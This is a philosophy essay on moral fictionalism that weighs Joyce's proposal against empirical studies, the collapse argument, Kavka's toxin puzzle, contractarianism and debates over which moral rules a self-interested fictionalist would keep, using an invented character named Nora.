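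The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion, because these experiments produced hardly any disbelievers. In one study, Nadelhoffer and colleagues asked 804 people how far they agreed with the statement "I have free will", on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had read unrelated facts averaged 83, and those who had spent 15 minutes reading statements against free will averaged 73. A group that averages 73 still mostly believes in free will, whereas Nora would put her agreement with "I have moral obligations" at or near 0.

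Even this small change may partly reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted to hear. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026, *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*) found in two experiments that people who had read a text against free will still reported weaker belief in it the next day, and in one of them a week later. In a third experiment, the team kept participants from connecting the questionnaire with the reading, and the difference disappeared.

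Long-standing beliefs might matter more than a text that someone reads in a laboratory. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free* records a 2023 study by Genschow in which people who believed more strongly in free will were more willing to help others. According to the study's title, however, belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, predicts helping better. Buttrick and colleagues also found that people who expressed less belief in free will did not cheat more, regardless of what they had read. Correlations like these cannot show what would happen to someone who changed her mind, because people who believe in free will may differ from sceptics in many other ways.

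### Pills and games

Experiments on doubt bear on what people lose when they stop believing. The fictionalist also has to show that something a person knows to be untrue can make up for part of that loss, and the usual evidence that it can comes from placebos. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues published a trial of 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. The researchers gave one group pills, told them the pills were inert, like sugar pills, and said that placebos had produced real improvement in earlier studies. The other group took no pills but had the same contact with staff. After three weeks, the patients who had taken the pills reported more improvement.

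These patients were told the truth about what they were doing and still seemed to benefit. Likewise, Nora need not deceive herself about why she keeps up the moral fiction. But the patients were not asked to make-believe anything. They could take the pill while thinking, correctly, that it contained no medicine and that taking it might help. Joyce's error theorist, by contrast, has to go along with a claim she rejects, that she is obliged to go no matter what she wants.

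The benefit also seems to be mostly in how people feel, but Joyce needs an effect on what people do. In 2025 Johannes Fendel and colleagues combined about sixty trials of open placebos and found a small average improvement, mainly in participants' ratings of their own condition and very little in objective measurements. Since participants know whether they have received a pill, some may report feeling better because they expect to or want to be helpful. Swallowing a pill is also easy and doesn't require patients to give up anything they want, whereas Nora has to give up a day at the beach.

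A 2017 study of children by Rachel White and colleagues comes closer to her situation. The researchers gave 180 four- and six-year-olds a dull computer task for ten minutes and let them leave it at any time to play a more enjoyable game on a tablet. Some children asked themselves "Am I working hard?" Others asked the same question using their own names. A third group pretended to be a hard-working character such as Batman and asked whether Batman was working hard. The children who pretended spent the most time on the task, and those who thought of themselves as "I" spent the least.

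In this experiment, a fiction that the children could recognise as fiction changed their behaviour while something more attractive was available, as Joyce hopes moral fiction will for adults. But it did so over ten minutes, with only a game at stake, and young children enjoy pretending to be Batman. Nobody has shown that pretending to have an obligation would help an adult in the same way.

The children who used their own names also did better than those who said "I", though they weren't pretending to be anyone else. The researchers attributed the results to psychological distance, the idea that people control themselves better when they look at their situation from outside. If that is right, Nora might get some of the same help by asking, "What ought Nora to do, given what Nora wants?" An abolitionist could recommend this, since the "ought" would be hypothetical.

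### What a direct test would look like

Joyce's sit-ups example suggests a fairly cheap experiment. Researchers could ask several hundred people who want to get fit to exercise for six months. Half would tell themselves each day that they must do exactly fifty sit-ups, even though they knew the number was arbitrary. The others would resolve to do about fifty on most days. If the strict group exercised more, this would support Joyce's view that an exaggerated thought can be more useful than an accurate one. But the experiment would not show whether the thought of a categorical reason can motivate someone who believes there are none.

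To test that, researchers would need people who already accept error theory, because the free will experiments suggest that a short text does not produce a settled conviction. They could recruit philosophers, students and others, interview each one to check that they sincerely deny moral claims, and then randomly assign them to one of three groups.

- People in the make-belief group would follow Joyce's advice and think about everyday decisions in moral terms.
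- People in the resolution group would make firm plans, tell their friends about them and think about whoever would suffer if they didn't follow through. They would avoid moral terms.
- People in the last group would receive no advice.

The comparison between make-belief and resolutions matters most, because Lenman doubts that pretence adds anything. The researchers could also include moral believers to see how much of belief's force make-belief retains. In Nora's invented example, she needed it to retain more than a third, a guess that a study could replace with a measurement.

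Participants would then make promises that were inconvenient to keep. Each month, for example, they might agree to spend a Saturday morning helping someone with a tedious job. The evening before, the researchers would arrange for them to receive a more attractive offer. Before some of these offers, participants would summarise an argument for error theory, and before others, an argument about whether numbers exist. This would test the objection that a fictionalist's resolve fails when she remembers that morality is a fiction. If the make-belief group kept more promises than the resolution group only when they had not been reminded of error theory, Joyce's proposal would depend on people being distracted from error theory. If the make-belief group kept more even after the reminder, his critics would have underestimated make-belief.

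The study would have to be large. Suppose people in the resolution group kept 60 per cent of their promises and people in the make-belief group kept 70 per cent. If each person made one promise, the study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Error theorists are scarce, so it would be better to observe each one many times. With twelve promises each, and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, about 95 people in each group would be enough. Comparing promises with and without a reminder would need more people, since each kind would be only part of the total.

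Participants would know which advice they were following and might keep promises because they thought the researchers hoped they would. Genschow, Protzko and Braem's experiments suggest a partial remedy. A separate team could arrange the promises, so that participants did not connect them with the interviews about morality. Participants would have to consent in advance to some concealment.

The interviews would need to continue for several years, because some participants might become moral believers again, as Maria might, and others might stop thinking in moral terms. The share who did neither would indicate how stable the attitude is.

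Even if an experiment found that the fiction helps, the effect might depend on habits left over from a moral upbringing. Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing people who recently accepted error theory with people who accepted it decades ago. If the habits fade, the fiction should help the second group less. To find out whether the fiction could work for people who never believed in morality, researchers would have to study children whose parents taught them morality as a fiction from the start.

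## Whether the fiction survives an examination of its own purpose

Even if experiments showed that moral make-believe helps people keep tedious promises, an error theorist who thought about why she uses the fiction might find she could no longer endorse it. People who set their watches ten minutes fast to avoid missing trains have a small version of this problem. The trick works as long as they glance at the watch and hurry, but because they know why it is fast, they can subtract the ten minutes when they want another coffee.

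Nora could run into this problem without remembering error theory. On Friday evening she might ask what the point of keeping her word is, as people with no interest in philosophy often do. A sincere believer can answer that she owes it to the neighbour whether or not it has a point. Nora can say the same within the fiction, but her considered answer is that keeping her word usually benefits her, so she may go on to ask whether it will this time.

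### The collapse argument

The worry that people cannot keep using the fiction once they understand it leads to the following argument against Joyce.

1. The fiction is useful only if people do not reopen its rules case by case.
2. Its only justification is that it is useful.
3. Anyone who sees this has reason to reopen a rule whenever breaking it would pay.
4. So anyone who understands the fiction loses the benefit of it.

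The conclusion assumes that people do what they see reason to do. Joyce could reply that they often don't, and that Nora may leave a rule alone out of habit. But if the fiction lasts only because she ignores reasons she recognises, she can't approve of the way she keeps it, and her attitude is not stable under reflection.

Morris gives a psychological version of the argument. He suspects that the rules can't have the finality Joyce wants if people are allowed to recalibrate them. He traces the tension to an advantage Joyce claims for make-belief over belief, which is that a fictionalist can drop a rule that harms her, whereas a believer has to put up with it for as long as she thinks it true. If Morris is right, the freedom to drop rules makes make-belief attractive but also weakens it.

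A rule can make an unconditional demand and exist for a practical reason without contradiction. A speed limit of thirty applies even to drivers in a hurry. Drivers who know that the council chose the number to reduce accidents, and may change it next year, don't conclude that they may set their own limits. But the council and the drivers are different people, and the police enforce the limit. Nora has to set the rule and follow it herself, with no one else to enforce it, so Morris's charge is really that one person cannot do both.

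### When to review a rule

The premise that people must not reopen the rules case by case is plausible, but it does not imply that they must never review them. Nora could set aside a day each January to ask whether her rules still serve her. She might decide to keep promises except when doing so would injure somebody, and then leave the matter until the following year. Joyce's recalibration fits this arrangement, since a rule needs to be final only while Nora is applying it.

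However, nothing stops her from holding an extra review on Friday evening. She needs a way to tell good occasions for review from bad ones, and Hinchman (2009), in *Receptivity and the Will*, proposes one as part of a general account of weakness of will. He thinks a rational person acts on her earlier judgement by trusting it, much as a dancer follows a partner's lead. She should reopen the question when, and only when, she has evidence that her earlier judgement was untrustworthy. One of his examples is a dieter whose mother-in-law has baked a cherry pie. The dieter may wonder whether he considered such awkward occasions when he decided to diet and, if not, why he should trust that decision now, but he also knows that there will always be an awkward occasion.

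By this standard, Nora has no reason to review her rule on Friday. When she adopted the fiction, she already knew that there are no obligations and that she was adopting it because it was useful, so remembering either fact gives her no evidence that she judged badly. The invitation to the beach doesn't either, since she adopted the rule because she expected offers like it. But if she learned that the neighbour had hired a removal firm, she would have good reason to reconsider. She can therefore treat the rule as final against some considerations but not others, so Morris's two requirements are compatible after all.

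But Hinchman thinks this sensitivity to evidence has to work without deliberation. On his view, someone who consciously wonders whether to trust her earlier decision is already deliberating again. Nora can benefit from his standard on Friday as long as nothing prompts her to apply it consciously. If she does apply it that way, she might still reach the right answer, but she'll be thinking about the beach as she decides.

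### Useful habits and useful acts

A fictionalist must accept that usefulness is the fiction's only justification, since she has rejected any moral reason for keeping it. But both habits and single acts can be useful. Joyce recommends make-belief as a lasting habit, and *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, notes that the best rules or dispositions may differ from the best acts. The collapse argument starts from the claim that the fiction is useful as a habit and concludes that Nora has reason to check whether each act is useful.

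An invented example shows why this step can fail. Suppose Nora sometimes has a chance to keep £500 that belongs to someone else when nobody seems likely to find out. One time in ten she misjudges this and is caught, which costs her £8,000 in lost work and friendships. If she takes ten such chances, she will on average gain £500 nine times and lose £8,000 once, leaving her £3,500 worse off. She does better with a rule against taking any of them, even though nine of the ten thefts would have paid, because she can't tell in advance which one will go wrong.

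In this example, Nora has reason not to look for profitable exceptions, and she can recognise that reason without forgetting anything. The result depends on how well she judges the risk. If she were wrong one time in seventeen, the gains and losses would balance, and if she were wrong less often, she would be better off stealing whenever it looked safe. She is also likely to overestimate her accuracy when she wants the money.

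### Resolutions that it is rational not to reopen

The premise that Nora has reason to reopen a rule whenever breaking it is advantageous resembles a principle the philosopher Richard Holton discusses in his work on resolutions, which are intentions formed to withstand later temptation. In *Strength of Will*, a lecture handout, Holton (2009) compares two views about which intentions a person should form.

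- According to the Weak Link, she should not form an intention if she believes that, when the time comes, it will be rational for her to reconsider and revise it.
- According to the Strong Link, she should not form an intention if she believes that, if she were to reconsider it when the time came, she ought to revise it.

The views differ over cases in which a person would change her mind if she reconsidered but has good reason not to reconsider. In the earlier example, Nora can predict that by Friday she will prefer the beach to keeping her promise, so she will change her mind if she reconsiders then. According to the Strong Link, she should therefore not even intend to keep her promise. This would make most resolutions irrational, since people make them because they expect to be tempted. The Weak Link allows her to intend to keep it, as long as it will be rational for her not to reconsider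 on Friday.

The Strong Link follows from the Weak Link only if a person ought to reconsider whenever doing so would reasonably lead her to revise. Holton denies that she always ought to. Temptation tends to change people's judgements as well as their desires, so reconsidering on Friday might lead Nora to judge that the beach is the better choice. If she doesn't reconsider, her judgement stays the same, and she can resist the temptation without acting against what she currently thinks best.

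This answers a puzzle that Bales and Handfield (2021) describe, in which the same act seems rational given a person's present beliefs and desires but irrational given his resolution. They point out that beliefs and desires often shift when people are tempted, so the puzzle threatens the authority of resolutions in general.

Holton also allows a person to think about the reasons for a resolution without reopening it, which he calls rehearsing the reasons as opposed to reconsidering. Nora could tell herself on Friday that she keeps promises because people who can rely on one another do better, and stop there. If she can do this, she can examine the fiction's purpose without damaging the fiction, because asking why she has the rule differs from asking whether to follow it tonight. But the two questions are closely related, and asking the first may lead her to ask the second.

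Holton holds that sticking to a resolution takes effort, namely the effort of refusing to reconsider it. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he cites evidence that this effort uses up willpower as physical effort uses up a muscle's energy. Other psychologists have since disputed the evidence, but if refusing to reconsider is tiring, Nora can't depend on it for every promise. Joyce's distracted fictionalist would have an easier time, since the question never occurs to her.

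*Resolution and Resolve* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, raises a problem about people to whom the question does occur. Many philosophers analyse a resolution as an intention to do something combined with a further intention or desire not to be put off. The article questions why the further intention would help, since temptation makes the reasons for giving in very vivid. Nora may have an excellent reason not to reconsider and hardly notice it while she is thinking about the sea.

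Nora's reason for not reconsidering the rule is abstract, but the make-believe thought that she can't let the neighbour down is vivid and could keep her from reopening the question. So the fictionalist can accept Holton's account of why it is rational not to reconsider, and recommend make-believe as a way to keep from doing so. The fiction then helps Nora carry out a decision that she can justify without it, so she can examine the fiction's purpose and approve of it, provided that she has no easier way to keep the question closed.

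### A breach that is secret, certain and profitable

So far the case for leaving the rule closed has depended on the risk that Nora will judge badly if she reopens it. Now suppose she judges perfectly well. Years ago the neighbour gave her an envelope containing £500, and she promised him that after his death she would send it to his cousin. He has now died, nobody else knows about the envelope, and she could use the £500. She isn't swayed by a passing desire, and she will never regret keeping the money.

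*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a similar case. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have this intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will already be in your account by then. You are free to change your mind after midnight, but you can't plan to, because then you wouldn't intend to drink it.

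Kavka concludes that you would find it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to win the money. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but when the afternoon comes you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. People cannot intend something just because intending it would benefit them, any more than they can believe something for that reason.

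The envelope fits this pattern if the neighbour was a good judge of character. He trusted Nora for years because he could tell she would keep a promise even when she had nothing to gain. Suppose his trust brought her favours worth £2,000, and a day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000. The outcomes compare as follows.

| What the person does | Toxin | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Forms the intention or habit and acts on it | $990,000 | £2,000 |
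| Never forms it | 0 | 0 |
| Forms it but doesn't act on it | $1,000,000 | £2,500 |

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that it is rational to drink the toxin. On his view, a person should carry out a plan that was best to adopt as long as doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Someone who intends to drink and then drinks ends up with $990,000, and without the plan she would have had nothing. Similarly, Nora does better by being trusted and sending the envelope than she would have done if her neighbour had never trusted her. The bottom row shows more money, but Gauthier would say that people who reason in the way that leads to it never reach that outcome, because the scanner or the neighbour would have detected that they wouldn't follow through.

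Gauthier's view would also help Joyce say when people should recalibrate a rule. Nora should drop a rule once she would be better off never having adopted it, but not merely because breaking it would benefit her more than keeping it.

But the neighbour has died, so Nora can have both his past trust and the £500. He would not have trusted someone who reasoned this way from the start, but nothing she does now can make him withdraw his trust. Many people will find it hard to see why she should give up £500 because of what a plan achieved years ago. And if Gauthier is right, she has sufficient reason to send the envelope without any moral fiction. She might still need the fiction to motivate her, but not to justify what she does.

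*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* suggests a reply based on the psychologist George Ainslie's idea of private side bets. A person makes such a bet when she treats her present choice as a test of how she will behave in future, and so stakes her confidence in herself on it. If Nora keeps the money, she learns that she breaks her promises when nobody is watching, and she may find it harder to rely on her own rules. If that loss matters more to her than the £500, she does not gain by breaking her promise. But she has little at stake if she can regard the envelope as a unique case.

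Another reply is that resolving to do something may itself give a person a reason to do it. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* examines this view. A standard objection is that people could then create reasons for foolish acts by resolving to do them. Kavka notes an exception that avoids this difficulty, in which someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself could intend to drink the toxin, because her pride would give her a reason to drink it. Nora might likewise be too proud to keep the envelope. Her reason would then be hypothetical, and an abolitionist could act on it too.

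Joyce's own method is available to Nora but not to Kavka's contestant. The billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts, but Nora is free to forget why she has her moral habits. If she goes on thinking morally without examining the matter, she might post the envelope the day after the funeral. She could even have approved of this before he died, since his trust depended on her being that sort of person.

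If she examines the matter after his death, however, none of her own ends gives her a reason to return to the rule, unless pride, affection for the neighbour or a private bet is at stake. In this case the collapse argument succeeds, and the fiction guides her only while she doesn't examine its purpose. Such cases are probably uncommon, because people are seldom certain that a breach is secret. Joyce could also accept the loss, since he claims only that make-belief has more benefits than drawbacks overall. But promises to the dying and chances to cheat anonymously are among the cases in which people most want others to have firm rules.

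### Knowing how the device works

A more general objection is that moral thinking works only while people do not notice how it works. Campbell's doctoral dissertation, *Breakdown of Morality* (2012), argues for this view and applies it to sincere moral judgement as well as make-belief. Campbell thinks moral judgements are commitment strategies, which hold people to a course of action by reducing their real or apparent flexibility. People adopt some of these strategies deliberately. For example, an addict may sign a contract that forces her to donate to an organisation she despises if she is caught using drugs, and the contract works just as well when she understands it.

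Campbell argues that moral judgement works by turning people's attention away from their own motives and values. For example, Nora feels that she must keep her promise and doesn't notice that this feeling depends on what she cares about. Campbell thinks that if she noticed this, her judgement would keep its meaning but lose motivating power. He concludes that people should give up moral discourse and learn to attend to their values directly.

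Dockstader's *Reactionary Moral Fictionalism* (2019) uses Campbell's view against Joyce. Dockstader doubts that someone who has studied error theory and moral psychology, and so knows what moral judgements are for, can go back to using them as if she didn't.

The strength of this objection depends on what people must fail to notice, and when. Campbell writes that people who make moral judgements are unaware of how these relate to their motives, "at least not while making the judgments". If Campbell needs only this, Joyce can agree, since distraction fictionalism is a way of not attending to such things while making moral judgements. The objection would defeat Joyce if moral judgement could not motivate anyone who had ever learned how it works, but that claim seems too strong, since psychologists who study guilt presumably still feel guilty when they forget a friend's birthday.

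Campbell's view does help explain why the timing of reflection matters. The addict can study her contract while she craves the drug, and it will still restrain her. Nora can't safely do the same with her sense of obligation. She can examine it in January, when she isn't about to act on it, but on Friday she does better to think about the neighbour.

Dockstader proposes a fiction that people could examine at any time. He advises individual error theorists to give up moral thought quietly and to use moral language only where avoiding it would cause them trouble, for instance because others would see them as cold or even psychopathic. Nora could think about the purpose of this fiction without damaging it, just as people can follow rules of etiquette they know are arbitrary. But it wouldn't help her resist temptation. Dockstader doesn't think this matters much, because he finds it bizarre that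 someone clever enough to follow Mackie would need a fiction to stop her from stealing. This seems too quick, since being good at following arguments doesn't make it easier to get up early on a Saturday to carry boxes.

### What has to be insulated from what

Machuca's distinction between logical, epistemic and psychological insulation helps to show what a fictionalist needs. He finds the first two kinds implausible. If there are no witches, then nobody is a witch, and the truth of error theory should likewise count against particular moral beliefs. He argues against epistemic insulation by comparing moral belief with reading a thermometer. Someone who learns that the thermometer has never been reliable should give up the temperature beliefs she based on it, and someone who comes to think that her moral intuitions are unreliable should likewise give up the beliefs that rest on them.

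He divides psychological insulation into an extreme kind, in which people can't help keeping their moral beliefs, and a mild kind, in which they can choose to protect them. He compares the extreme kind to people's natural immunity to diseases that affect only birds, and the mild kind to the immunity they get from being vaccinated against some human diseases, either once or every few years.

According to Machuca, fictionalism does not involve any of these kinds of insulation, because a fictionalist has no moral beliefs to protect. He thinks she is merely dissociated from error theory, which she never abandons but doesn't attend to while absorbed in the fiction. Dockstader, by contrast, classifies fictionalism as psychological insulation, because fictionalists want to protect morality's usefulness from the discovery that it is false.

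Machuca and Dockstader disagree partly because Machuca is asking about protecting beliefs, while Dockstader is asking about protecting the use of moral thought. Machuca accepts that a fictionalist's moral thoughts and emotions are largely immune to her scepticism. So fictionalism needs the mild kind of psychological insulation, applied to the motivating force of moral thoughts and not to moral beliefs.

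Machuca's dissociation keeps Nora's attention off the claim that there are no obligations, but she must also avoid dwelling on why she acts as if there were. Here the comparison with vaccination is less encouraging. If the habit of moral thinking lasts for life, one decision to adopt it may be enough. But if Nora has to renew it every few years, she will have to remind herself each time that she is doing so because it is useful, which is the thought she wants to keep out of her mind when she acts. She can reduce the risk by renewing the habit at calm times, when she has nothing to gain by breaking a promise.

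### How conservationism fares

Conservationists such as Olson face a version of the same argument, because they too recommend moral thinking for its usefulness. A conservationist who understands her position knows that she has kept her moral beliefs because they are useful, so she can ask in a given case whether a particular belief is useful. She also has a problem that a fictionalist avoids, because belief aims at truth and she thinks she has conclusive evidence that her moral beliefs are untrue.

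This matters under Hinchman's standard. Remembering error theory gives a fictionalist no new reason to doubt her decision to make believe, because she took the theory into account when she made it. A conservationist, however, is reminded of evidence that her belief is false. She may have good reason not to think about this evidence, but she can't examine it and keep the belief without contradicting herself. This may be why Machuca describes Olson's position as a restricted form of irrationality and a clear case of self-deception.

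Olson replies that such compartments are common in everyday life. An error theorist who hears about a massacre on the news may, while she is angry, really believe that the killers did wrong. Olson compares moral beliefs to optical illusions in which two equal lines may look unequal even to someone who has measured them. He suggests that in unreflective moments that person may actually believe one line is longer.

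Machuca objects that Olson confuses beliefs with appearances. A stick half under water looks broken to people who don't believe it is, and an act may seem wrong to a fictionalist who doesn't believe anything is wrong. This is a good objection to using these examples as evidence for conservationism, since a fictionalist would describe them equally well. But it doesn't rule out that people sometimes form moral beliefs in the heat of the moment.

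If Olson is right that strong feelings push error theory out of mind, his error theorist will recover her moral beliefs most easily when she hears about a massacre, because she will be angry. But a promise to carry boxes arouses little feeling, and that is where she is most likely to need help. She can't just decide to believe again that she is obliged to go. A fictionalist has more control, because she can decide to go back to thinking in moral terms, as someone can go back to a novel, without persuading herself that any of it is true.

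A conservationist may still do better as long as she keeps her moral beliefs separate from her doubts about morality, because she actually believes she must go. If a friend questions her in moral terms, without raising doubts about morality as a whole, she can defend her view sincerely. This might be more useful than anything make-belief offers to someone who rarely reflects, but the fictionalist's attitude is easier to approve of and resume for someone who reflects often. Neither attitude gives her a reason to send the envelope once she has seen that nothing depends on it.

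### Lapses and lasting losses

The fiction can fail for an evening and then recover. Nora might remember why she keeps promises, go to the beach and resume her usual habits on Monday. That is a lapse, whereas the loss would be lasting if she could no longer take promises seriously after thinking about their purpose. According to the collapse argument, anyone who understands the fiction loses its benefit, but to establish a lasting loss, its proponents would have to show that she can't return to the fiction afterwards.

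Frequent lapses could still add up. Suppose Nora faces a serious temptation every month, and a third of the time she examines the fiction and sets it aside. She then lapses four times a year, or forty times in ten years. If each lapse has a 1 per cent chance of ending the habit for good, she has about a 67 per cent chance of still having it after ten years. If the chance is 5 per cent, she has only about a 13 per cent chance. These figures are invented, but they show that Joyce needs lapses to be both infrequent and easy to recover from.

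Whether a lapse does lasting harm may depend on what Nora learns from it. If she goes to the beach, then the neighbour does not help her the following Thursday, and she regrets her choice by her own standards. This gives her a reason to take her promises more seriously next time, so the lapse may even strengthen the habit. A believer who gives in to temptation can learn the same lesson.

If Nora keeps the envelope, she has £500, nobody is disappointed, and she has found out that breaking a promise can be safe. She could treat this as a single exception and carry on as before. But if she reflects honestly, perhaps at her January review, she'll find that her rule about promises doesn't serve her in cases like this, and usefulness is the only test the rule has to pass.

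## Which moral rules a fictionalist would keep

Besides keeping promises, Nora learned as a child to treat animals kindly, to send money when there is an earthquake overseas, and to leave the world in a decent state for people not yet born. If she tests all these rules for usefulness at her January review, she may find that some give her nothing in return.

Joyce usually describes the move to fictionalism as a change in people's attitude to morality that leaves its rules unchanged, and he hopes this continuity will make error theory less alarming. Gerritsen (2022) argues in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism* that this hope is unjustified because fictionalism also involves a second revolution, in the rules themselves, which its defenders have overlooked.

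### From a useful fiction to useful rules

Gerritsen relies on premises that Joyce accepts. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An error theorist's only reason to adopt a moral fiction is that it serves her preferences.
2. She can choose among many moral fictions, which contain different rules.
3. So she should choose the one that serves her preferences best.
4. The rules she already follows are very unlikely to be the ones that serve her best.
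5. So she should change some of her rules when she becomes a fictionalist.

Moral believers disagree about whether it is wrong to lie to a murderer looking for his victim, and about how much of their income they should give away. They try to settle such questions by working out which answer is true. A fictionalist thinks that no answer is true, so she can only ask which would be most useful to accept. She should ask this about a lasting set of rules because, as Joyce and Gerritsen both think, choosing afresh on each occasion would ruin the habit.

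In 2001 Joyce recommended accepting a general moral framework, without saying that every old rule must stay. The framework includes the claims that there are obligations, that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that torturing babies to pass the time is always wrong. People could fill in the rest with whatever they already accept. Gerritsen objects that the reason for having a fiction at all also settles what the rest should be.

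Joyce could deny that the rules have to be the best possible ones, since familiar rules might meet the modest standard of his 2011 article, which asks only for some benefit and no added disadvantage. Gerritsen replies that Joyce recommends fictionalism as the best policy open to an error theorist, and a policy is not the best if its rules could be better. She doubts that someone who thinks reasons depend entirely on preferences can also say that "good enough" will do. Her reply seems right but incomplete, because looking for better rules takes time and people make mistakes while they look. Someone who takes this into account may do best to make only large and obvious changes.

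### Duties to those who cannot repay them

To find out what the large changes would be, Gerritsen compares Joyce's fictionalism with the contractarianism of David Gauthier, who also defended drinking the toxin. Contractarians justify moral rules as terms people would agree to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that people who want only to satisfy their own preferences have reason to accept and obey such rules. He thought there are genuine moral requirements, so he was not an error theorist, but he and Joyce argue from the same starting point. Neither assumes any moral facts, both hold that people's reasons depend on their preferences, and both claim that moral rules benefit people because cooperation does.

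Gauthier explains more fully than Joyce why cooperation is in a person's interest. Nora does better if her neighbour restrains himself, for instance by returning the tools he borrows, but she can't expect this unless she restrains herself too. Pretending wouldn't be enough, because Gauthier thinks people would see through it. She needs a firm disposition to keep the rules, even when breaking them would benefit her.

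This gives Nora no reason to restrain herself towards anyone who can't do the same for her, and Gauthier accepted the consequences. Animals can't return her restraint, and neither can people in a distant society that hers has no dealings with. Those born after her death can't either, so on his view she does them no injustice if she leaves them an uninhabitable world. He did argue that overlapping generations form a chain of cooperation, but Gerritsen cites a 1999 paper in which Gustaf Arrhenius finds that this argument needs very implausible assumptions. Gauthier's theory also leaves out people whose disabilities or illnesses prevent them from cooperating on equal terms, sometimes because public places are inaccessible to them.

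Gerritsen concludes that the most useful moral fiction would have similar gaps. Nora would not think about these groups in moral terms, just as she doesn't when deciding whether to go for a run. So she would not pretend that she is morally permitted to harm them.

One reply is that people can't change their morality so freely. *Moral Fictionalism versus the rest* (Restall, Nolan and West 2005) defends fictionalism, and Gerritsen quotes its suggestion that people will find it easier to adopt a fiction that closely resembles current morality than to build a new one. She accepts part of this. A fiction is useless unless its thoughts can move people, and what moves them depends on what they are used to. Many people would gain by avoiding tax, for example, but they could hardly come to feel morally obliged to avoid it.

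But a rule can be easy to adopt and still do Nora no good. Gerritsen points out that a fictionalist doesn't have to invent duties, only stop applying some of the old ones. Gerritsen thinks many people would happily stop feeling obliged to donate to overseas disaster relief. Nora might slip back into the old thoughts for a while, but she would have the rest of her life to get used to the change, and her children could grow up with the shorter list of duties.

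This is a good answer to the claim that change is too hard, but the shorter list might work less well. If Nora learns to ask whether someone can repay her before she feels bound, she will ask it about her neighbour too, who has a bad back and may be unable to repay her. Joyce wants moral thoughts to prevent this sort of calculation. Gerritsen could reply that animals and future people are easy to recognise, so Nora can leave them out once and for all without assessing anyone's ability to repay her. That works for those groups, but anybody may become ill or disabled. A rule that bound Nora to her neighbour while he was well and released her when he fell ill would require her to keep checking on his health.

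Nora therefore has a practical reason to keep her rules about people in her own community simple and general. She also has a selfish reason to support rules that protect disabled people, since she may become disabled herself. This reason is weaker for conditions people are born with. Gerritsen's conclusion is more convincing about animals, distant strangers and future people.

A convinced error theorist might not mind. Gauthier's theory is false if it conflicts with duties that people really have, but fictionalism is only advice and can't be false in that way. Gerritsen grants this but objects that Joyce can no longer reassure people that error theory would leave their lives much as they are. She suspects that conservationists have the same problem, because they too keep moral thinking for its usefulness and ought to prefer the most useful beliefs.

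### Choosing a fiction for oneself

Gerritsen follows Joyce in asking which fiction a society of error theorists should adopt together. In a 2026 blog post, *Moral fictionalism, cooperation, and motivation*, Schwarz agrees with her about animals and future people but thinks she asks the wrong question, because nobody chooses a fiction for a group. A person can decide only which fiction to adopt herself, and perhaps which one to support in public.

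The difference matters because what is best for everyone to do together may not be best for each person to do. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and show what Nora gets. Her partner's payoffs mirror hers.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
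| Nora cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Nora defects | 5 | 1 |

Nora gets more by defecting, whatever her partner does. But two people get 1 each if they both defect and 3 each if they both cooperate. Suppose that people who hold a cooperative moral fiction always cooperate with one another. A group that could choose one fiction for all its members would choose this one, because it would raise everyone's payoff from 1 to 3. But if everyone else holds the fiction, Nora gets 3 by holding it and 5 by quietly not holding it.

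Schwarz infers that the best fiction for a purely selfish person is one in which things are good only if they serve her. On this argument, Nora would drop her duties to her neighbour along with her duties to animals, and if everyone did the same, everyone would be worse off. Lenman pointed to the same difficulty in remarking that individual choice brings in free riders.

Gauthier's claim that people see through pretenders suggests a reply. Suppose that a partner spots a non-holder with probability p, and then defects. If Nora doesn't hold the fiction, she gets 1 when her partner spots her and 5 when he doesn't, so her average is

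5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

She gets 3 if she holds the fiction, so holding it is better for her only if 5 − 4p is less than 3, that is, if p is greater than one half.

In practice, p might have to be higher. Partners may sometimes mistake a holder for a non-holder and defect against her, which leaves her with 0. If this happens one time in ten, she averages 2.7, and p must exceed 0.575. Some other people also probably won't hold the fiction. If partners make no such mistakes but only half of them are holders, p must exceed 0.6. If only one in ten is a holder, p must exceed about 0.85.

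A neighbour who has known Nora for years could probably tell more than half the time whether she takes her promises seriously, but someone who buys her old car online probably couldn't. People who expect to meet her again can also remember how she behaved and refuse to deal with her, so she has more to lose by breaking the rules with them. If she cared only about herself, she would therefore have reason to hold a fiction that covered people who know her well, and much less to extend it to strangers. Schwarz is not persuaded that she would have reason to hold even the narrower fiction, though he doesn't argue the point.

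He also rejects the suggestion that a selfish fiction would be harder to live by because people could hardly recommend it to others and would find it tiring to preach one code and follow another. The suggestion is better than he allows, since Nora couldn't feel morally obliged to put herself first, just as she couldn't feel obliged to avoid tax. But she doesn't need a selfish duty, because she could go on praising the old rules in public and stop feeling bound by them when she deals with strangers.

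### Where concern for others comes from

Schwarz prefers another answer, that fictionalists advise each person to adopt whichever fiction best serves the desires she has, without prescribing what she should want. Those desires are not all selfish. Schwarz, for example, cares about other people, animals and people yet to be born, and doesn't want anyone to treat them cruelly. The fiction that best served these desires might well give moral value to all these people and animals, which would also fill some of the gaps Gerritsen found.

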